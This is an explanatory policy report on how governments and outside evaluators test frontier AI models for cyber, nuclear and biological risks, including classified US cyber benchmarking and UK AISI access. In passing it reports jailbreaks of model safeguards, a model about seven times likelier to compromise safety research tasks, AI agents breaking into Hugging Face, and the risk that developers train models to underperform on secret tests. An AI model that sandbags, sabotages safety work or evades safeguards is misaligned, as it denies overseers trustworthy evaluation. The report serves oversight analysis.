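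A related doubt is that models should have few nuclear secrets to reveal, because developers train them mostly on public text. The standard answer is the *Progressive* case, in which the government complained that Morland had combined public facts into something new. Models are good at combining public facts. Zhang and Henderson also worry that AI systems that carry out research on their own might reconstruct secrets with the help of other tools.

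The argument that fissile material is the main obstacle is harder to answer, and it seems right about the case people usually imagine, an amateur with a laptop. It is weaker for a government that already has the material, or the plants to make it, but lacks experienced designers, because the shortage of expertise could be what slows its programme. Help with getting material would matter too, and OpenAI's definition of the risk covers speeding up "access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected" as well as building one.

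Some nuclear and radiological threats don't require an attacker to obtain fissile material. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use suitable sources. The Frontier Model Forum gives attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological material as an example of misuse, and these don't require the attacker to acquire or build anything nuclear.

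These threats are easier to carry out than a nuclear explosion but would usually do much less harm, so whether they count as severe depends on each company's threshold. A radiological attack might kill few people and still cost more than $1 billion to clean up. That would qualify as severe harm under OpenAI's governance framework, but it is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

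The sceptics' case is therefore strong against the idea that a chatbot could give a lone individual a nuclear bomb, but much weaker against the other threats. It also leaves open how much a model would help someone who already has the material, a factual question that NNSA's red-teamers were in a position to study. Even a one-sentence finding from NNSA, such as whether a given model offered any real advantage over textbooks, would help settle the argument without revealing a design. Without such findings, both sides are arguing from the physics of bombs and a few old cases.

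Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on blocking later steps toward a weapon. Controls on fissile material are the clearest example, and they work whether or not anyone has tested the model. They would do less against a state that makes its own material, and a model's advice might be most useful to such a state.

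## What changed when US cyber testing became classified?

Nuclear weapons information is secret by law from the moment it exists, whereas US testing for cyber risk is partly secret because of a decision President Trump made in June 2026. Until then, the main government tester was the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI (now CAISSI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, gave CAISI the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to focus on.

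By May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the new ones, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so secret cyber tests were already possible.

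### What Trump ordered

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it is about defending computer systems. The only section on testing models gives three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, is separate from NNSA, the nuclear agency.

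The departments also had to set a threshold, and the order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that reaches it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's main adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Trump did not mention CAISI, but Commerce, acting through NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process. The NSA's director doesn't have to consult Commerce about individual models.

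The second half of the section sets up a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or permit. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that he rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

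Only the access is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, complained on X that a company can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". Under the order, assessments are shared with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. Declining access could also be risky. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

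The table compares the new process with CAISI's earlier testing.

| | CAISI's testing before June 2026 | Testing under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The NSA's director |
| Risks | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Secrecy | Led unclassified tests, could use classified settings | Classified benchmark and threshold |
| Public reports | Some | None required |
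| Developer's choice | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary access, but no say over the label |

The threshold concerns only cyber, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. This may rarely matter, since the leading models tend to be strong at both. The order also doesn't stop the government from using the 30 days to test a covered model for other dangers.

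But while 30 days would be long enough for METR's suite, it would be too short for the Active Site trial, which included eight weeks in the laboratory. Ninety days would have been just long enough for a trial of that length if the team already had a laboratory and volunteers ready.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The story, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model testing. Some other officials were upset because they thought Trump had assigned a new group the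 work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. CAISI kept testing models internally.

The public lost fewer reports than you might expect from the figure of 40 evaluations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. However, the Journal described the halt as covering CAISI's model assessments in general, and the centre's job included biological and chemical risks. The order created no classified benchmark for those risks, so the halt made them less visible and no new test replaced the old ones.

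Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mostly on the basis of competition with China. He cited two CAISI evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said such work helps American developers avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The halt was meant to protect national security, but by this argument it also stopped reports that helped do so.

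The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, which might have been a natural time to lift the halt. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House has also chosen not to publish the framework itself. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not.

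Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August, reported that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several offices would take part in reviews. Industry had marked up a draft before the White House presented the final version at a meeting that month. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from 9 September, so companies had to rely largely on memory. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

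CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". UK AISI's results for Astra are public, but there is no public US result.

In October the White House moved to take closer control of the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that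 political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

CAISI still publishes general advice. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The three agencies' results for particular models stay private.

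Cairncross lost his job as National Cyber Director in November. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies. The NSA must consult the National Cyber Director about covered models, which for now means consulting the Director of National Intelligence.

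### What a secret test can do better

The strongest argument for classification is that it allows a more realistic test. The NSA watches how foreign governments' hackers work and may know of software flaws that nobody has made public. It could build tasks from that knowledge, unlike a civilian centre running unclassified tests, but whether it has done so is unknown.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to cheat on. A model can't recall a secret task the way Astra recalled a published flaw in one of OpenAI's tests. Developers have a motive to cheat too, because a high score may mean they have to wait 30 days before sharing a model with partners. If they knew the tasks, they could train the model to do badly on them.

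Publishing detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could also show attackers how to improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) opposes much of the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

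Most of these benefits require only that the tasks stay private. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential but still published how often Claude Mythos Preview completed its simulated attack. Only tasks based on intelligence need to be classified, and the government could still release a score on those without releasing the tasks. OpenAI has already announced that Astra reached the top of OpenAI's cyber scale, which weakens another possible reason for secrecy, that a list of covered models would show thieves which ones to steal.

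### What secrecy costs

Tests often contain mistakes, and outsiders can find them only if they can see the results. UK AISI published its success counts for Mythos Preview, so any reader can calculate that chance might explain the gap between the two versions. OpenAI published both its own results and Irregular's, so readers could see that the two might be defining "hardened" differently. If the NSA made a similar mistake or used an odd definition, only people inside the programme could notice.

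The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside party to catch errors. Its author, Mingyan Liu, would keep the benchmark classified but bring in independent assessors.

Classification also deprives other evaluators of a baseline for their own tests. If METR or UK AISI knew how models close to the NSA's threshold scored on those tests, they could use them as an early warning, and so could a small developer with no contacts in Washington. Biology has a similar problem, because nobody knows how a score on a cheap benchmark relates to success in a laboratory. In cyber, though, the NSA may already have the figures needed to work out the relation.

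Hickok thinks developers without security clearances might never learn the test results, so the engineers who would have to fix a problem may not hear about it. The NSA could write its findings at a classification level the company can see, as NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear filter. Hickok also notes that Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role, whereas approvals of drugs and vehicles leave records that outsiders can eventually check. Participation is also secret, so a company that stays out avoids awkward questions from its customers.

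The Congressional Research Service adds a security cost. Gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

### Was cyber chosen because of Mythos or because of the NSA?

The timing suggests Mythos was a large part of the reason. Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in April, and Anthropic withheld the model from the public while about 150 organisations used it to find and fix flaws. Trump signed the order less than two months later. The Next Web calls another of the order's measures, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a direct response to Mythos. Cairncross, who helped lead the response to the model, put the order into effect.

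NNSA has cleared nuclear specialists and has red-teamed Claude, yet Trump did not order a nuclear benchmark. This is only weak evidence that the availability of cleared staff isn't the whole explanation, because NNSA already led nuclear testing under other arrangements and may not have needed an order.

Risk is a better explanation for why cyber testing was classified first than for why it was the only kind classified. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat biological weapons as among their most serious concerns, and in the month of the order Anthropic was less sure than before that its newest model stayed below its weapons threshold. In September, CBS News reported that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. That report came too late to influence the order, but the White House has not announced a classified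 biology benchmark since.

The order's deadline and funding probably limited what it could cover. The departments had 60 days, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so they had to use the people and tools they already had. The NSA had plenty of both for cyber, but a classified biology benchmark would have needed a different lead agency, biologists with clearances and more time. The 30-day window would also have ruled out a wet-lab trial.

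Even so, this does not show that the government chose cyber because of the NSA's expertise. A government that had already settled on cyber would naturally have turned to the NSA, so the agency's role could be a result of that choice. Industry pressure is another possible reason for the narrow focus. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because it let companies take part without delaying releases, and benchmarking one risk is less of a burden than benchmarking four. The order gives no reason for leaving out the other risks, and the discussions behind it are private. The framework isn't classified, so the White House could publish it, and it might show whether reviewers look at anything besides cyber.

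## Which governments and outside evaluators can take part in classified tests?

US agencies run the publicly known classified tests. The NSA judges models against its secret cyber benchmark, and NNSA has red-teamed Claude for nuclear risk. Britain is the US ally best placed to take part, because it has its own nuclear weapons scientists and signals intelligence agency, and UK AISI regularly tests American models before release. However, most of the British testing on record is unclassified, and US decisions interrupted access to the models in 2026.

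A foreign tester may therefore lack the secret tasks and answers, the model, or both. Access to the tasks and answers depends on security agreements between governments, while access to the model depends on export law and the developer's willingness to share it.

### How a secret crosses a border

Security clearances are national, so a British official who has passed Developed Vetting, the UK's most thorough check, has no automatic right to see American secrets. The two governments first need an agreement on how each will protect the other's information. The British government then vouches for the official's clearance, and the US agency that owns the information decides whether the official needs to see it.

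US agencies also mark documents to show which nationalities may read them. NOFORN excludes all foreigners, however well vetted, and REL TO is followed by a list of permitted countries. The receiving government can't normally pass the material on without the owner's consent.

An ally's chance of seeing the NSA's benchmark may depend on how the benchmark is marked. The easiest partners would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share signals intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership. The NSA might share a task based on a hacking group that all five countries follow, but it would have more reason to hold back one based on a software flaw that only the United States knows about.

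The rules for Restricted Data are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to help an ally improve its nuclear weapon designs only if that ally has already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. That rules out Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Britain qualifies, and under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 the two countries' weapons scientists exchange design information. In 2024 the two governments made the treaty permanent, so they no longer have to renew part of it every ten years.

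Under the treaty, a British weapons scientist could in principle judge a model's answers alongside an American one. Britain could also write a test based on its own secrets. Neither government would be likely to announce such work, so outsiders can't tell whether it has happened. The treaty doesn't provide access to a model, because it binds governments and the models belong to companies.

### What Britain has tested

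In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to develop tests together and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cyber and software development, and the institutes published reports on both models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on more than 30 frontier systems and lists cyber, chemistry and biology among its subjects. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so AISI has a close link to people with secret knowledge of real attacks.

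Most of the published work from that link is advice. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch and had worked with the NCSC on guidance for companies and regulators, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The British test closest to what a classified cyber benchmark might contain came out on 1 December. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, so a model has to find a route that the builders didn't know about. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours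 and cost $168, so the computing for all 12 probably cost around $2,000.

OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of its model with the cyber safeguards switched off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that, according to OpenAI, this version also predated the public release. Britain therefore had the kind of model access that a serious test needs. But without a published score on the NSA's benchmark, outsiders can't tell whether Zero Energy is harder or easier than the classified tasks.

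### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no practical way to separate its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

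The directive relied on export controls, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule can stop a British engineer at a Californian testing company from prompting a controlled AI model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the directive also covered citizens of allied countries, and the terms Anthropic described had no exception for people with clearances or for government testers.

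The order came out of a disagreement that outside testers could have helped settle. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. UK AISI, one of the organisations that red-teamed Fable's safeguards before launch, could have offered an informed outside view, but the ban now covered its foreign staff.

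The testers' earlier findings would not have settled the matter alone. In the Lords debate, one peer said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including one that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this. Anthropic claimed only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Both statements can be true. How much a narrow jailbreak matters depends on what it unlocks.

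On 27 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of users, MeriTalk reported. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), explicitly mentions deemed exports. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and it reopened Fable worldwide on 1 July.

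The ban left UK AISI's pre-launch testing intact but obstructed follow-up work, such as checking the disputed jailbreak or the changes Anthropic made in response. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A testing organisation with international staff would have to do the same, and might be unable to use its best person for a job.

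### Testing after the Americans

Access became uncertain again on 1 September, this time without a public order, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Yet the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

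On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The earlier British tests are consistent with that policy only if US agencies had finished their own tests first each time.

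Executive Order 14409 may explain the request, because it lets the government see a covered model before "other trusted partners" do. Rosen and O'Brien point out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the government can also help choose those partners. If foreign institutes count as partners, Washington has a say in whether they get a model early and how soon. Timing can matter as much as permission, because a tester who gets the model a few days before release can do little more than Apollo Research did in its three days with Astra.

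The White House dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, but they count from Politico's report to the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so the real interruption may have been longer. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it.

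Parts of this account are unconfirmed. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions about the change, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Butcher also blames the White House for the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic made that decision about three weeks before Politico's report, so either the government had made an earlier request or Anthropic acted on its own.

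UK AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that changing this would take legislation. Even if Britain passed such a law, a US export order could forbid what it required.

### Canada, Japan, Brussels and the rest

Other allies have much less documented access. The table ranks governments roughly by how fully they could take part in a classified US test, based on their public agreements and best-documented tests.

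| Government | AI testing body | Best-documented tests | Channel for US secrets | US nuclear design information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA, NNSA, CAISSI | Unreleased models; cyber, nuclear, biology, chemistry | Own clearances | Yes |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Unreleased models; cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Five Eyes | Yes, under the 1958 treaty |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Joint exercises | Five Eyes | No |
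| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | Joint exercises | Five Eyes | No |
| New Zealand | Not a founder of the international network | Unknown | Five Eyes | No |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Joint exercises | Bilateral agreement | No |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Joint exercises | Bilateral agreement | No |
| Singapore | Institute based at a university | Led joint exercises | Bilateral agreement | No |
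| European Union | AI Office | Joint exercises | EU–US agreement | No |

The intelligence agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand already handle American secrets, so the NSA could share a cyber test with them more easily than with a civilian institute in Tokyo or Seoul. But these agencies can't test an unreleased model until its developer supplies it.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore have institutes that know how to evaluate models, but their security ties with the United States were built around military information. Japan's clearance system for sensitive economic information, which lets the government vet people in private companies, only began in 2025. Anthropic signed an agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025 to cooperate on evaluation methods. Singapore's institute belongs to Nanyang Technological University, so a government agency would probably need to run any classified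 test there.

Unlike UK AISI, the EU's AI Office is backed by a legal power to test models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. Such a demand could conflict directly with an American export order, and a developer caught between the two might withdraw the model from Europe, much as Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone in June. Legal access also wouldn't give the AI Office the secret knowledge needed to judge the model's answers. Even for access to EU secrets, member states vet their own citizens.

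The institutes do test models together. Ten governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, including all those in the table except New Zealand. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. In a 2025 exercise covering ten languages, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and intellectual property, and compared how AI and human judges scored the replies.

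Another exercise in 2025 tested AI agents on tasks from public benchmarks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber attacks. All three exercises therefore used unclassified material, and their main purpose was to learn whether institutes using the same test would get comparable results. A classified version would need rules for sharing secrets among all members of the network, which includes Kenya as well as close intelligence partners of the United States.

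Shared software makes this kind of cooperation easier. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use UK AISI's Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A country can therefore copy most of Britain's method without access to the same models.

Governments can also test open-weight models without needing permission. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests, and the UK AI Security Institute later found that the gap had narrowed. A government without access to an American model could therefore learn something about similar abilities some months later, by testing an open one. The institute warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jump by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Attackers could also download an open model as soon as the government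 could.

Governments without either kind of access have to rely on other people's reports. While Fable and Mythos were offline in June, a Norwegian centre reviewed Anthropic's system card for them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. It also highlights UK AISI's finding, which Anthropic had reported under a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The centre could cite this result only because UK AISI had access and Anthropic published the finding.

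### Evaluators without clearances

Private organisations can hold clearances too. Contractors run the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, so many of the scientists best qualified to test a model for nuclear risk are not government employees. RAND and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations, run research centres for the US government and employ cleared staff.

An American AI evaluator needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material, and it can't apply for one on its own. A government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a particular piece of work. Investigators check whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its staff need individual clearances, which normally require US citizenship. Apollo Research, which is British, would face more obstacles than METR, which is American, but METR would still need a sponsor. Evaluators don't usually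 publish which employees hold clearances, so it isn't publicly known how many evaluators already have cleared staff.

Rosen and O'Brien find no apparent role for independent evaluators in the NSA's benchmarking. One of their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubts that government staff alone can keep up with new models and wants rules that would give qualified outsiders access. O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who get clearances in advance, so that they can help in an emergency without waiting for vetting.

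The case against admitting more governments and outside evaluators is that each one adds a way for secrets to leak, and that evaluators often work for the developers they would be judging, as Irregular does. A firm that had seen the NSA's tasks could unintentionally pass hints to its clients. A reserve of cleared evaluators, paid by the government and independent of the companies, would avoid much of this, but its members would have to give up commercial testing work or keep it strictly separate.

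Uncleared firms can still contribute. The security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security helped build UK AISI's advanced hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A private firm could likewise supply tasks for a classified test without learning the scores.

Otherwise, private evaluators use proxies, and how well these work depends on the domain. Cyber has the best proxies, because an attack on real software either works or fails, and evaluators can check the result without classified information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, one of the suites Irregular ran on the model, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges but only 30% of the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are a rough guide at best.

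Biology has only weaker proxies, such as the harmless viruses and proteins used in the laboratory trials. For nuclear weapons, private evaluators can test only textbook physics and engineering.

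## How scarce are the specialists who can judge the answers?

Private testers who avoid classified material still need a way to check whether a model's answers are right. A program can often do this in cybersecurity, but biology and chemistry usually require specialists, and most published tests have relied on a few dozen of them at most.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, show what a non-specialist would miss. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until challenged, and then it readily changed the plan. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by about a factor of ten, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. General testers would mostly be in the second group, and might report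 that a plan works when a specialist would see that it doesn't.

Automatic marking can also misjudge answers if the marking scheme is crude. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks manufacturers run on orders. Anthropic warns that the scoring can pass a design that would never produce a working virus and may reject some valid ones. It plans to stop using the test.

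It also takes a specialist to judge how dangerous a correct answer is. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards set a new high score on that kind of test, but that the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

A recent exercise suggests that AI is narrowing the gap between specialists and other scientists. Frontier Design Group, working with Anthropic, paired five biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The specialists'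 main advantage was noticing small technical problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

Five teams are too few to measure the gap, and the "generalists" all had doctorates in microbiology. The organisers also needed independent experts in the field to grade the plans. The exercise therefore suggests that AI can help a biologist work in a neighbouring specialty, but it doesn't show that a biologist could grade that work.

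### Making the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which cost an estimated $0.4 million, shows how much specialist work can go into a test that other people can then run cheaply. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. They had to ask about laboratory problems that would hold up someone making a dangerous virus while leaving out explicitly hazardous material, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. Someone who didn't know the field could easily write questions that were harmless but irrelevant to the threat.

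Other virologists then answered the questions to provide a human baseline. According to Zhang and colleagues, whose novices took the same test, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person has to pick out all the true ones. Experts who had not seen the question before got 15 to 30 minutes for it and could use any resource except AI models and help from colleagues. At that pace, one answer to each of the 322 questions takes 80 to 160 hours of virologists' time.

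The experts, who have doctorates in the subject, averaged only 22.1%, according to Anthropic. Much of the reason may be that the scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. By the same calculation, Mythos 5.1's score of 58% corresponds to judging about 93% of statements correctly. The model is still clearly ahead, but the gap between 80% and 93% is smaller than the gap between 22% and 58%.

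A low human score can also mean that the virologist who answered a question disagreed with the one who wrote it. Someone who knows the subject at least as well as they do must then work out who is right. Zhang and colleagues think the field is reaching a point where "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system they tested).

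Virology is also too broad for any virologist to be an expert in all of it. A person who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may never have grown another. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from each person's own sub-areas. This was a fair comparison, since questions from outside those areas would have made the model look better. But matching questions to expertise quickly shrinks the supply of experts. If SecureBio's 36 virologists were spread evenly over a dozen sub-fields, there would be three in each.

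Another SecureBio test, World-Class Bio, covers subjects so narrow that very few people have mastered them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, compared with about 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. There are probably too few people with that knowledge to write the questions, check them independently and also provide a meaningful human score.

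Experts' work is therefore moving from answering questions to judging open-ended conversations. SecureBio's virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians questioned GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and found that it gave experts real help, but its judgement was limited, so a person still had to guide it. This assessment takes specialists' time for every new model, whereas SecureBio had to pay for the VCT baseline only once.

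### How many specialists take part

The table lists groups of specialists who took part in some recent tests. Most helped set the standard the model was compared against, and the others rated the model or worked with it.

| What the specialists did | Number |
|---|---|
| Answered SecureBio's virology questions | 36 virologists |
| Set pass marks for two other OpenAI question sets | 19 and 12 scientists with doctorates |
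| Helped OpenAI set a level of concern for a protein task | 14 outside experts |
| Designed RNA sequences, for comparison with Mythos 5.1 | 57 people, since 2018 |
| Planned a crop defence using Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists with doctorates |
| Rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons | At least 3 chemists |

The 57 people in the fourth row took a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics, which has collected their results since 2018. They are among the strongest candidates in the US job market for people who combine machine learning with biology. Dyno has collected about seven results a year, so a tester could not gather a similar baseline for a new task in the few weeks before a release.

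Novices are far easier to find than specialists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model for which the organisers invited more than 7,000 non-specialists through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and vetting left 527 usable red teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.

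Small groups of experts also produce unstable results. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, meaning its help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it a 0, considering it a very weak assistant. The average of the three ratings is 2, but it would be 3 without the third chemist. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, but the people best qualified to give that score would be world-leading experts themselves.

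### The people who know how to run a trial

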